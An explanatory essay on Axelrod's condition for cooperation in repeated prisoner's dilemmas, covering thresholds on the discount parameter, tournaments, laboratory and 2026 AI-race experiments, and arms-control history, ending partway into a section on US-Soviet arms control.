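# The shadow of the future: Axelrod's condition for cooperation and AI races

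## Axelrod's condition and the theory of repeated games

The shadow of the future is the influence that expected future meetings have on what people do now. The political scientist Robert Axelrod built a theory of cooperation between rivals around it. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) asks when cooperation will emerge "in a world of egoists without central authority". He answers that self-interested rivals can cooperate with nobody to enforce the bargain, provided that they expect to meet again and that the later meetings matter enough to them compared with what they could gain by cheating today. This is more hopeful than the answer Thomas Hobbes gave in the seventeenth century, which was that cooperation would not emerge without central authority and that people therefore needed a strong government.

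Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, traces his work on cooperation to a concern about international politics and the risk of nuclear war. No single authority governs all states, or all the companies and states that develop advanced AI. Each developer might prefer that everyone pace the work, advancing AI capabilities no faster than safety research, yet fear being the only one to slow down. If so, Axelrod's condition applies to them, and whether they meet it depends on a few quantities that the theory defines exactly.

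### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the underlying game in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, which was interested in game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners to make the idea easier to follow. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will choose. In Axelrod's standard example a player's points are these:

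| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

T is the temptation to defect alone, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone. If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 5 instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 instead of 0. Defecting is better either way, so both players defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

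Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce the dilemma. Axelrod also requires R to exceed the average of T and S, so that the players cannot do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. The two players' payoffs need not be equal, or even comparable. He assumes that the players cannot make binding promises, change each other's payoffs, leave the game or eliminate the rival. Each player can judge the other only by its past moves.

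### The weight of the next round

The game ends in mutual defection if it is played only once. Repetition lets each player reward or punish the other, and how much that matters depends on the discount parameter w, the weight of the next round relative to the present one. Axelrod gives two reasons why w is below 1. People value a payoff less the longer they have to wait for it, and there is always some chance that the players will not meet again. Multiplying these two factors gives w, so if there is a 95 per cent chance of another round, and a player values a payoff one round away at 95 per cent of the same payoff today, w is about 0.90.

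Because of the second reason, w can drop quickly when one side looks weak. Axelrod's examples include the allies who abandoned Pompey once they thought his prospects hopeless, and the customers of a failing manufacturer who begin to claim that the goods are defective and refuse to pay. Trying to drive a rival out of business also lowers w, because it puts the future of the relationship in doubt. Axelrod thought this extremely risky between major powers, and pointed to Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor before American sanctions could weaken Japan further.

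Discounting by w turns a stream of payoffs into a single value. One point in every round is worth 1 + w + w² + w³ + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − w). At w = 0.9 that is 10 points, so unbroken mutual cooperation, at 3 points a round, is worth 30.

### Two thresholds

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Whether cooperation can be an equilibrium depends on w, the payoffs, and how the players respond to a defection.

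Take the harshest response first. Grim trigger is the strategy that cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. Against it, a player who always cooperates collects R/(1 − w). A player who defects collects T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + wP/(1 − w). Putting the defection off does not help, since the choice is the same in every round until somebody defects. Cooperating is at least as good when

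R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w),

and multiplying through by 1 − w and rearranging gives

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs this is 2/4, or 1/2. A defector gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). The gain and the losses balance when all the later rounds together count for as much as the present one, which happens at w = 1/2.

Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, notes that grim trigger sustains cooperation in less favourable circumstances than any other strategy can, so below w = 1/2 the players have no cooperative equilibrium. The change at the threshold is abrupt. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give an example of the dilemma with the same threshold. Below 1/2 the only equilibrium is defection in every round, and at exactly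 1/2 many others appear, including permanent cooperation.

TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, needs a higher w. This is the strategy that won Axelrod's computer tournaments. Because it remembers only one move, Axelrod could prove that just two ways of cheating it need checking. One is to defect always, which TIT FOR TAT answers with defection from the second round on, exactly as grim trigger does, so the condition is the one already derived. The other is to alternate defection and cooperation. The alternating player collects T, S, T, S and so on, worth (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Cooperating is at least as good as that when

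w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

which is 2/3 with the standard payoffs. TIT FOR TAT is stable only when w meets both conditions, so the larger figure, 2/3, is the one that binds.

Three values of w bring out the difference. These are the total scores of a player who faces TIT FOR TAT:

| w | Always cooperate | Alternate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 26.3 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

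(Axelrod's book prints 6.2 for alternating at w = 0.3. The formula gives 5.5, and the ranking is the same.)

In the middle row, where w = 0.6, a player who always defects against TIT FOR TAT does worse than one who always cooperates, but a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating does slightly better than the cooperator. Over each pair of rounds, the alternating player gets 5 and then 0, while the cooperator gets 3 and then another 3 that counts for only 1.8, a total of 4.8. TIT FOR TAT punishes a defection once and then forgives, and at this w one punishment is too small to deter the alternating player. Grim trigger still sustains cooperation at 0.6 because it never cooperates again after the first defection.

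Threatening permanent retaliation is risky, and Axelrod calls grim trigger a very dangerous strategy for the player who uses it. If that player once mistakes a cooperative move for a defection, or if the rival tries a single defection to see what happens, cooperation ends permanently for both. The threat also can't deter a rival who hasn't heard of it in advance. A harsher punishment therefore lets cooperation survive with a shorter shadow of the future, but it makes each error more damaging.

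### How slow detection shortens the shadow

Axelrod stresses that w is the weight of the next move relative to the current one, however much time passes between them. The relevant interval is therefore the detection lag, the time between a defection and the moment the other side can see it and respond. Axelrod applied this to arms control, concluding that an agreement can be stable only if violations are detected before they have accumulated so far that the victim's response no longer deters.

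Suppose, for illustration, that each month of delay multiplies the value of a payoff by 0.98, so that a point a year from now is worth about 0.78 today. If each side can respond to a defection after one month, w is 0.98, far above both thresholds. If the response takes 24 months, w falls to 0.98^24, or about 0.62, which is below the 2/3 that TIT FOR TAT requires. The players are as patient as before and the monthly payoffs are the same, but a defector now collects the temptation payoff for two years before the other side responds. TIT FOR TAT fails once the lag passes 20 months, and grim trigger fails once it passes about 34.

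Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) supply the formal basis for this kind of calculation in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*. They consider players who learn of each other's moves up to K rounds late, and split the game into K + 1 interleaved "threads". If the lag is at most two rounds, rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on form one thread, and rounds 2, 5, 8 and so on form another. In each thread, the players respond only to earlier moves in that thread, which they have always learned of by then. Each thread is therefore an ordinary game with no lag and a smaller discount parameter, equal to the original raised to the power K + 1.

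From this they prove that players who are patient enough can sustain with a lag anything that sufficiently patient players can sustain without one. They extend the result to lags with no upper limit, and to news that occasionally never arrives, under stronger assumptions about how accurate the news is or whether the players can talk. These theorems are reassuring if players can become more patient. If the monthly weight is fixed at 0.98, as in the example, the only remedy of this kind is faster detection.

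### When the players can see the end

The derivation assumed that there is always a chance of another round. Suppose instead that both players know the game will last exactly ten rounds. In round 10, there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. In round 9, both know they will defect in round 10 whatever they do now, so cooperating gains them nothing and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1. This is the last-round problem, and it is just as severe in a game of ten thousand rounds.

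The argument fails at its first step if the end is uncertain. If each round is followed by another with probability 0.9, the players never reach a round that they know to be the last, and in every round they weigh the same present gain against the same future loss.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews an argument, apparently due to the philosopher Gregory Kavka, that cooperation unravels even when the players don't know which round will be the last, as long as an upper limit on the number of rounds is common knowledge. If both players know that the game cannot go beyond round 1,000, they know they would defect in round 1,000 if they got there, and the unravelling starts from that point even though the game will probably stop much earlier. Becker and Cudd observed that cooperation unravels even without such a limit if the chance of continuing eventually falls, and stays, so low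 that defection pays, and both players can work out when this will happen.

These arguments are valid, but they assume a lot about the players. Each must identify the round at which the future stops being worth protecting, believe that the other has identified the same round, and believe that the other believes this too. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. So a vague sense that the contest must end some day does little harm by itself, but a publicly known end date can undermine cooperation.

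Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that self-interested players can cooperate even when both know which round is last. They wanted to explain why people in experiments often cooperate for much of a finite game, contrary to the unravelling argument. Their explanation requires only that a player be slightly unsure what type of opponent they face. Suppose that one player, Row, is an ordinary self-interested player, but the other, Column, thinks there is a small chance that Row can only play TIT FOR TAT.

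If Row ever makes a move that TIT FOR TAT would not make, Column's doubt about Row disappears, both players know they are in the ordinary finite game, and both defect from then on. Row therefore has a reputation to protect, and while many rounds remain, it is worth more than the gain from a single defection. Column also has a reason to cooperate until Row first defects. Doing so risks one sucker's payoff, but it offers a chance of mutual cooperation for the rest of the game. That chance equals the probability Column assigns to Row being a TIT FOR TAT player, and it justifies the risk if enough rounds remain.

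Kreps and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of rounds in which either player defects, and the bound depends on the size of the doubt, not on the length of the game. With the standard payoffs, their formula guarantees that Row plays TIT FOR TAT while more than 62 rounds remain if Column's doubt is 10 per cent, or more than 602 if it is 1 per cent. They note that the bounds are loose, so the true figures may be much smaller. But the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation in a rivalry with only five or six moves left unless the doubt is large.

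The kind of doubt also matters. In a second model, the doubt is whether the other player might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. A cooperative equilibrium exists, but only if both players suspect this of each other, and there are also equilibria without lasting cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin later generalised the point, showing that a theorist who chooses which kind of irrationality the players suspect in each other can support any outcome that an endless game would allow, even if the probability of that irrationality is arbitrarily small.

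### The folk theorem

That range of outcomes is very wide. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) shows that in an infinitely repeated game, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that they all prefer to an equilibrium of the single round. As in grim trigger, they keep to the arrangement until somebody breaks it, then play the one-round equilibrium for good. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point per round.

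Fudenberg and Maskin proved a stronger version for games in general. Patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. This always holds with two players, but with three or more it requires a further technical condition, which lets the group reward those who carried out a punishment. Results of this kind are called folk theorems.

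Much of the difficulty in these proofs is making the punishers willing to punish. Under grim trigger, players in the prisoner's dilemma are willing, because once both expect defection, defecting is the best either can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is not true of TIT FOR TAT. Suppose one of two TIT FOR TAT players defects by accident. If the other retaliates, the two fall into alternating defections, worth (T + wS)/(1 − w²) to the retaliator. If the other overlooks it, cooperation resumes at once and is worth R/(1 − w). Comparing these same two quantities gives the 2/3 threshold. So when w is above 2/3, which is the range in which TIT FOR TAT deters cheating, a player who has been cheated once would do better to overlook it.

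A long shadow of the future makes full cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it, because the folk theorem allows other outcomes too. Suppose both players cooperate in half the rounds, and in the other half the same player always defects while the other cooperates. The defector averages 4 points and the other player 1.5. Both do better than the 1 point they would get from mutual defection, so with enough patience this unequal arrangement is also an equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium however long the shadow is. Axelrod proves this for every value of w and every set of payoffs, since there is no point in cooperating with someone who never will.

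Axelrod replied that cooperation can start in small clusters. At w = 0.9, two permanent defectors each score 10 against one another. A TIT FOR TAT player scores 9 against a defector and 30 against another TIT FOR TAT player, so TIT FOR TAT newcomers can outscore a large population of defectors if about 5 per cent of their meetings are with one another. Two established rivals have no such population around them, but a similar calculation applies to their beliefs about each other. A player choosing between TIT FOR TAT and permanent defection should try TIT FOR TAT if the chance that the rival is also playing it exceeds 1 in 17.

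That is easy in the standard example because the sucker's payoff is only one point below the payoff for mutual defection. If the sucker's payoff were −20 instead of 0, the required chance would rise from 6 per cent to 57 per cent. The grim trigger threshold would still be 1/2, since it does not depend on the sucker's payoff. Rivals who could keep an agreement going indefinitely may therefore be unable to start one, if the first to hold back would lose too much in the round before the other responds.

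## Computer tournaments and laboratory experiments

The folk theorem allows so many outcomes that it cannot predict how anyone will play. Axelrod wanted to know which strategies do well against other thoughtful players. He found laboratory studies of little help because in nearly all of them the players were new to the game. So he invited specialists to write programs that would play against each other.

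### Axelrod's two tournaments

Game theorists from five disciplines submitted 14 programs to the first tournament. Each program played 200 rounds, at the standard payoffs, against every other entry, a copy of itself, and RANDOM, which cooperated or defected with equal probability. Programs were ranked by average points per game, so one could win without outscoring any opponent. Two programs that always cooperate earn 600 points each in a game, and two that always defect earn 200. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted the winner, TIT FOR TAT, which was the simplest entry and averaged 504 points.

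Axelrod calls a strategy nice if it is never the first to defect, though in this tournament he allowed defections in the last few rounds. The top eight programs were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs scored about 600 each when they played each other. Grim trigger, which never cooperates again after the other player defects, came seventh of the eight. All the entrants knew that the game would last exactly 200 rounds, so the last-round problem should have prevented cooperation from the start, but the nice programs cooperated with each other until at least the last few rounds.

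JOSS played like TIT FOR TAT but also defected after 10 per cent of its rival's cooperative moves. When the two met, JOSS's first unprovoked defection, in round 6, started a run of alternating retaliation. Another in round 25 led to mutual defection for the remaining 175 rounds. JOSS scored 241 points and TIT FOR TAT 236, though each could have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

Axelrod sent this analysis to everyone who entered the second tournament, which drew 62 programs from six countries, many written by computer hobbyists. RANDOM played again. Each round now had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which makes w 0.99654 and the median game 200 rounds long. In practice, Axelrod drew five game lengths beforehand and used them for every pair. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, infer that these were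 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds. The entrants did not know the lengths, so they could not plan for the last round.

TIT FOR TAT won again, and again only Rapoport had submitted it. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen. How well forgiveness worked depended on which other programs were entered. TIT FOR TWO TATS, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. It came 24th in the second because programs such as TESTER, which finished 46th, looked for opponents that didn't retaliate right away and then defected against them every other round.

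Axelrod then simulated a series of generations in which the number of copies of each program was proportional to its score in the previous generation. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weak programs. It declined as these disappeared and was extinct by generation 1,000. TIT FOR TAT led throughout and was still growing faster than any other program.

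Axelrod concluded that TIT FOR TAT succeeds because it is nice, retaliates at once, forgives after one punishment, and is simple enough for rivals to recognise. He did not call it the best strategy, because he had proved that no strategy is best against every possible opponent when w is high. He also named three programs that would have beaten it in the first tournament.

The tournaments are weaker evidence about the shadow of the future itself, because Axelrod never varied it. A w of 0.99654 is far above the thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3, so he learned which strategies do well when his condition is easily met.

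### Critiques of TIT FOR TAT

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost everyone uses it, no small group of newcomers can spread. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved that no strategy without an element of chance is evolutionarily stable when future payoffs matter enough. For example, in a population of TIT FOR TAT players, a TIT FOR TWO TATS player does exactly as well as everyone else because nobody defects. Suppose a few players then join who defect once and play TIT FOR TAT afterward. At w = 0.9, an ordinary TIT FOR TAT player falls into alternating retaliation with them and earns 23.7 points. A TIT FOR TWO TATS player ignores the opening defection and earns 27, so TIT FOR TWO TATS spreads.

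Boyd later qualified the result in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*. He showed that if players always have some chance of making a mistake, a pure strategy can be stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Permanent defection and a modified TIT FOR TAT both meet that requirement. The original TIT FOR TAT does not, because when w is high, a player using it would do better to overlook a single defection by another TIT FOR TAT player.

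Errors also hurt TIT FOR TAT more directly. After one mistaken defection, two TIT FOR TAT players take turns retaliating until another mistake, which may restore cooperation or produce mutual defection. If errors are rare and the game is long, the pair spends a quarter of its time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter in mutual defection. Each player averages 2.25 points a round instead of 3, the same as if both chose every move by coin toss.

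One repair is generosity, which means sometimes answering a defection with cooperation. Another is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and changes it after P or S. If two players use this strategy and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round, receive P, and return to cooperation. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1993) reported in *Nature* that win-stay, lose-shift did unexpectedly well in simulations with mutation and selection.

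These repairs require a longer shadow of the future. If a generous player forgives a defection with probability g, the value of w needed to deter occasional cheating rises from (T − R)/(R − S) to (T − R)/[(1 − g)(R − S)]. With the standard payoffs, forgiving one defection in ten raises it from 0.67 to 0.74, and forgiving one in three raises it to 1, which no real rivalry reaches. Win-stay, lose-shift has the same problem at these payoffs. A player who cheats gains 2 points now and loses 2 in the next round, so cheating yields a slight net gain whenever w is below 1. Rivals who often misread each other therefore need either a longer future together or less to gain from cheating.

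Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, questioned the tournament's design. (Anatol Rapoport, who entered TIT FOR TAT, is a different person.) They took the scores from the first tournament, split its 15 programs into three groups of five, and sent each group's winner to a final. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, TIT FOR TAT won 11 per cent of the time, and an entry by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30 per cent. But nice programs, which are never the first to defect, won 99.7 per cent of these tournaments between them, so changing the format removed TIT FOR TAT from first place without helping the programs that defected first.

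They also ranked the programs by games won instead of points. TIT FOR TAT came last because it can never outscore the player it faces. Games won is a strange standard for a prisoner's dilemma, where each player is supposed to care about its own total. A player who cares only about finishing ahead has no use for mutual cooperation. The objection still applies where rivals value being ahead for its own sake, as companies in a technology race may.

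In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can choose its chances of cooperating after each outcome so that its gain over the mutual-defection payoff is always, say, three times its rival's gain. The rival can punish this extortion only by hurting itself, and it earns the most by cooperating. Yandell's *A Twist in Evolutionary Game Theory* reports a finding from a year later that a selfish strategy of this kind fails over time in an evolving population. Two players who extort each other both get only the mutual-defection payoff, so extortion does worse as it becomes more common.

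In the largest recent test, Knight and colleagues got the surviving 1980s code running and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. TIT FOR TAT won 63 per cent of the reruns and a program by Otto Borufsen, which ranked third in 1980, won 31 per cent, so Axelrod's tournament might have had a different winner with other random numbers. Borufsen's program plays much like TIT FOR TAT but can break out of alternating retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether the opponent looks random or hostile.

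The field suited TIT FOR TAT. Programs cooperated in 75 per cent of moves, since many entrants had read about the first tournament and designed their programs to cooperate with its winner. When Knight and colleagues made 1 per cent of moves go wrong, cooperation fell to 65 per cent and Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of TIT FOR TAT. They also ran a field of 272 strategies. Researchers had trained most of the leading strategies by computer search, and these cooperated with each other while exploiting weaker opponents. Borufsen's program came 16th, the highest of the 1980 entries. In another field, which included extortionate strategies, a generous strategy related to the extortionate ones came first and TIT FOR TAT fourth.

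The critics have disproved the claim that TIT FOR TAT is the best way to play, though Axelrod never quite made it. Their results do not affect his condition on w. They ask which strategy does best when the future is long, and none of them found a way to sustain cooperation when it is short. Axelrod had also proved that any strategy that is ever willing to cooperate first can resist invasion only if w is high enough. This applies to the generous and trained strategies as well as to TIT FOR TAT.

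### People in the laboratory

Testing the condition itself requires changing w and seeing whether people respond. The economist Pedro Dal Bó did this in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005). In some groups, a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued. The probability of continuing was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so games lasted one, two or four rounds on average. Other groups played games of exactly one, two or four rounds. Players changed partners between games and had time to learn.

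Cooperation rose from about 9 per cent of choices when there was no second round to 27 per cent at w = 1/2 and 38 per cent at w = 3/4. Comparing these games with games of fixed length is more informative, because the expected number of rounds is the same. In the opening round, about 46 per cent cooperated when the game would last four rounds on average, against 35 per cent when it would last exactly four. For two-round games the figures were 31 and 13 per cent. People were therefore responding to the possibility of another meeting as well as to the number of meetings they expected.

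Even at w = 3/4, though, most choices were defections. Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette studied why in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011). Players can use grim trigger's threshold to judge whether cooperation is worth continuing with a partner who is sure to reciprocate, but not whether cooperating with a stranger is worth the risk.

Suppose the stranger is as likely to defect always as to play grim trigger. A player who also chooses grim trigger earns R/(1 − w) with a cooperative partner, and S + wP/(1 − w) with a defector. Always defecting earns T + wP/(1 − w) and P/(1 − w) respectively. Averaging each pair and comparing them, cooperation is at least as good when

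w ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S).

With the standard payoffs, this threshold is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for grim trigger when the partner is certain to reciprocate. TIT FOR TAT gives the same figure because it does exactly as well as grim trigger against either of these partners. The threshold now also depends on the sucker's payoff. If S were −20 instead of 0, it would be 0.92.

Dal Bó and Fréchette fixed T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, and varied R and w. Each person played many repeated games with changing partners. These are the approximate cooperation rates over all rounds:

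| R | w | Grim trigger threshold | Stricter threshold | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 18% |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 35% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 20% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 59% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 76% |

In the second and fourth rows, w is above grim trigger's threshold but not the stricter one. Full cooperation was an equilibrium there, but people cooperated only 18 to 20 per cent of the time. Exceeding the stricter threshold raised cooperation a great deal but did not guarantee a high rate, which was only 35 per cent in the third row. Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2018 survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found the same pattern across many experiments, with cooperation common only where w was well above the stricter threshold. Most people's choices fitted a few simple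 strategies, chiefly permanent defection, grim trigger and TIT FOR TAT.

Fixed endings also undermine cooperation, but more slowly than the theory predicts. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed earlier experiments and ran a new one with games of four and eight rounds. With practice, players settled on cooperating until a certain round, as long as their partner did, and defecting after that. The first defection moved earlier from game to game, in the direction that the unravelling argument predicts. But when the game was long and cooperation paid well, this shift was so gradual that a lot of cooperation remained at the end of the experiment. Players therefore seem to learn gradually to exploit a known end date, and those who go through the contest only once have little opportunity to learn this.

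### The AI-race experiments of 2026

None of those experiments mentioned AI. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and told them they were rival companies seeking technological supremacy. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize.

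Unsafe moves raised a player's own risk of a setback. Only a player who won or tied could suffer one, and it meant losing everything. Its probability was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the predictions that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that their attitudes to risk, measured by a choice of gambles, would predict their moves. The data supported neither prediction. From round 2 on, people chose Unsafe 56.4 per cent of the time at 90 per cent risk, 55.8 per cent at 60, and 64.0 per cent in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later.

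The clearest of the other patterns they found was that people copied their rivals, with the odds of an Unsafe choice more than twice as high if the opponent had just made one. The link with falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is much less certain. Among players who had both just chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and is not significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first move. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated association is in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations do not establish causes.

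The experiment is a poor test of Axelrod's condition. In a single round, two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. When only one player was Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the Safe rival earned 0.6. P is therefore larger than R, which makes the round a game of Deadlock, in which both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The grim trigger formula gives a threshold of 3.5, but w cannot exceed 1.

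A dilemma appears only over the race as a whole. Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 each when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, but only 27 when it is 60 per cent and 7 when it is 90 per cent. Yet always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium in any of the groups, because a rival who chooses Unsafe once and Safe thereafter stays half a step ahead and takes the whole prize at little risk. Most of the money depended on the final ranking, and the players did not meet again after the race.

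Fernández Domingos and Han also used the same ending rule in every group, so their experiment cannot show whether a longer shadow of the future would have made people more careful. It provides better evidence of reciprocity. Participants copied Unsafe moves, which suggests that reciprocity can spread risk-taking as easily as restraint.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (August 2026) repeated the race with language models. Over the first five rounds, the seven models they compared with people chose Unsafe between 17 per cent (GPT-5-nano) and 83 per cent (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) of the time. People chose it 56 per cent of the time. Each model tended to stick to a narrow range of behaviour, while the human players covered nearly the full range. The opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but for several other models the level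 of risk or the gap in the race was a better predictor.

It is unclear whether the models were reasoning about the race at all. Pham and colleagues tested how well a separate, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 per cent of the time.

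## The record between rival states: nuclear arms control and the US-China AI talks

The evidence about rival governments comes from history, which is messier than a laboratory experiment. An experimenter sets w and immediately shows each player the other's move. Governments have to guess how long a rivalry will last, and they often need spies or satellites to learn whether the other side has kept its word.

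Political scientists took up Axelrod's idea in 1985, when the journal *World Politics* devoted an issue to cooperation between states. Kenneth Oye edited the issue, which became the book *Cooperation Under Anarchy* the following year. Anarchy here means only that states have no government above them. Oye (1985) observed in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that states therefore cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises.

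Axelrod and Robert Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, explained much of the variation in cooperation by the payoffs, the shadow of the future and the number of players. Larger groups make it harder to identify a cheat, to retaliate against the cheat alone, and to find anyone willing to take on the burden of punishing. The shadow of the future is strengthened by long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about others' actions and quick feedback when those actions change. The last two together amount to a short detection lag. Axelrod and Keohane thought the shadow of the future explained why states often cooperate more readily over trade than over security, even when the payoffs are similar. Trading partners expect to deal with each other indefinitely, but a successful surprise attack may leave the victim unable to respond.

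Institutions can lengthen the shadow of the future without enforcing anything, by supplying information and by linking issues so that cheating on one agreement puts others at risk. Suppose that a state that cheats on a trade agreement gains 2 points now and loses 3 later, while one that cheats on an arms agreement gains 3.5 and loses 3. If the agreements are separate, the trade agreement survives and the arms agreement fails. If cheating on either ends both, a state that cheats on both gains 5.5 and loses 6, so both survive. Axelrod and Keohane warned that linked issues can also be incompatible, in which case a dispute over one undermines cooperation on the other.

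Joanne Gowa, reviewing Axelrod's book in 1986, objected to its assumption that players are egoists, who want as many points as possible and don't care how many the rival gets. States with no protector may care a lot, since a rival can turn today's gains into weapons. Axelrod had written that the payoffs already include whatever concern a player has for the other's interests. His formula then still holds, but the threshold it gives can change a lot. If each state subtracts from its own points a fraction k of its rival's, grim trigger's threshold with the standard payoffs becomes (2 + 3k)/(4 + k). This is 1/2 when k is 0 and 0.78 when k is 1/2. When k is 1, each state cares only about its margin over the other, and the threshold is 1, so grim trigger can't sustain cooperation however much the states value future payoffs.

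Gowa also objected that Axelrod treats each state as a single player. In practice a legislature, an army or an industry can block an agreement that would benefit the country as a whole.

### Bargaining before enforcement

States can nearly always write a treaty in more than one way, and those that would accept any of several versions still disagree about which is best. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) therefore models cooperation in two phases. States first bargain, making offers or holding out until the other side gives way, often without knowing the least the other side would accept. Once they agree on a deal, they enforce it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the usual condition on w applies. The bargaining depends on the enforcement phase, because states that expect a deal to last know they will have to live with its terms.

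Suppose one version of a deal gives a state 3.2 points a round and another gives it 3, and its rival has the opposite preference. The extra 0.2 a round is worth 0.2/(1 − w) over the life of the agreement, which is 0.4 points at w = 0.5, 2 points at 0.9 and 20 points at 0.99. Holding out for one more round loses the state 2 points, the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, whatever w is. Holding out is therefore pointless at 0.5 and can at best break even at 0.9. At 0.99, holding out for a round is worthwhile if there is about a one in ten chance that the rival will give way. The rival makes the same calculation, so both may wait a long time.

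A long shadow of the future makes an agreement easier to keep but can make it harder to reach. Fearon argues that this may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than the older theory could. Duncan Snidal noticed a similar effect in 1985 but thought the stability of a lasting arrangement would usually outweigh it.

Barbara Koremenos's 2001 work on flexible agreements suggests a way round the problem. States that are unsure how a treaty's benefits will be divided can sign it for a limited period and renegotiate when they know more. At w = 0.99, limiting the deal in the example to ten rounds cuts the value of the better terms from 20 points to 1.9, which is less than the loss from one round's delay. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ran for 25 years from 1970 before its members made it permanent in 1995.

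However, an expiry date creates a publicly known last round, so states that do not expect to renew the deal face the last-round problem. If the states instead expect to renew it on the same terms, the first negotiation decides who gets the better deal for good, so each side again has an incentive to hold out. A limited term works best when both sides expect to keep cooperating but regard the terms as open to renegotiation.

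### Missile defences, multiple warheads and anti-satellite weapons

Steve Weber's *Cooperation and Discord in U.S.-Soviet Arms Control* (1991) applies Axelrod's approach to three kinds of weapon. The rivals were the same each time and expected to remain rivals for decades, so differences in their general patience are unlikely to explain why they limited one weapon and not another.

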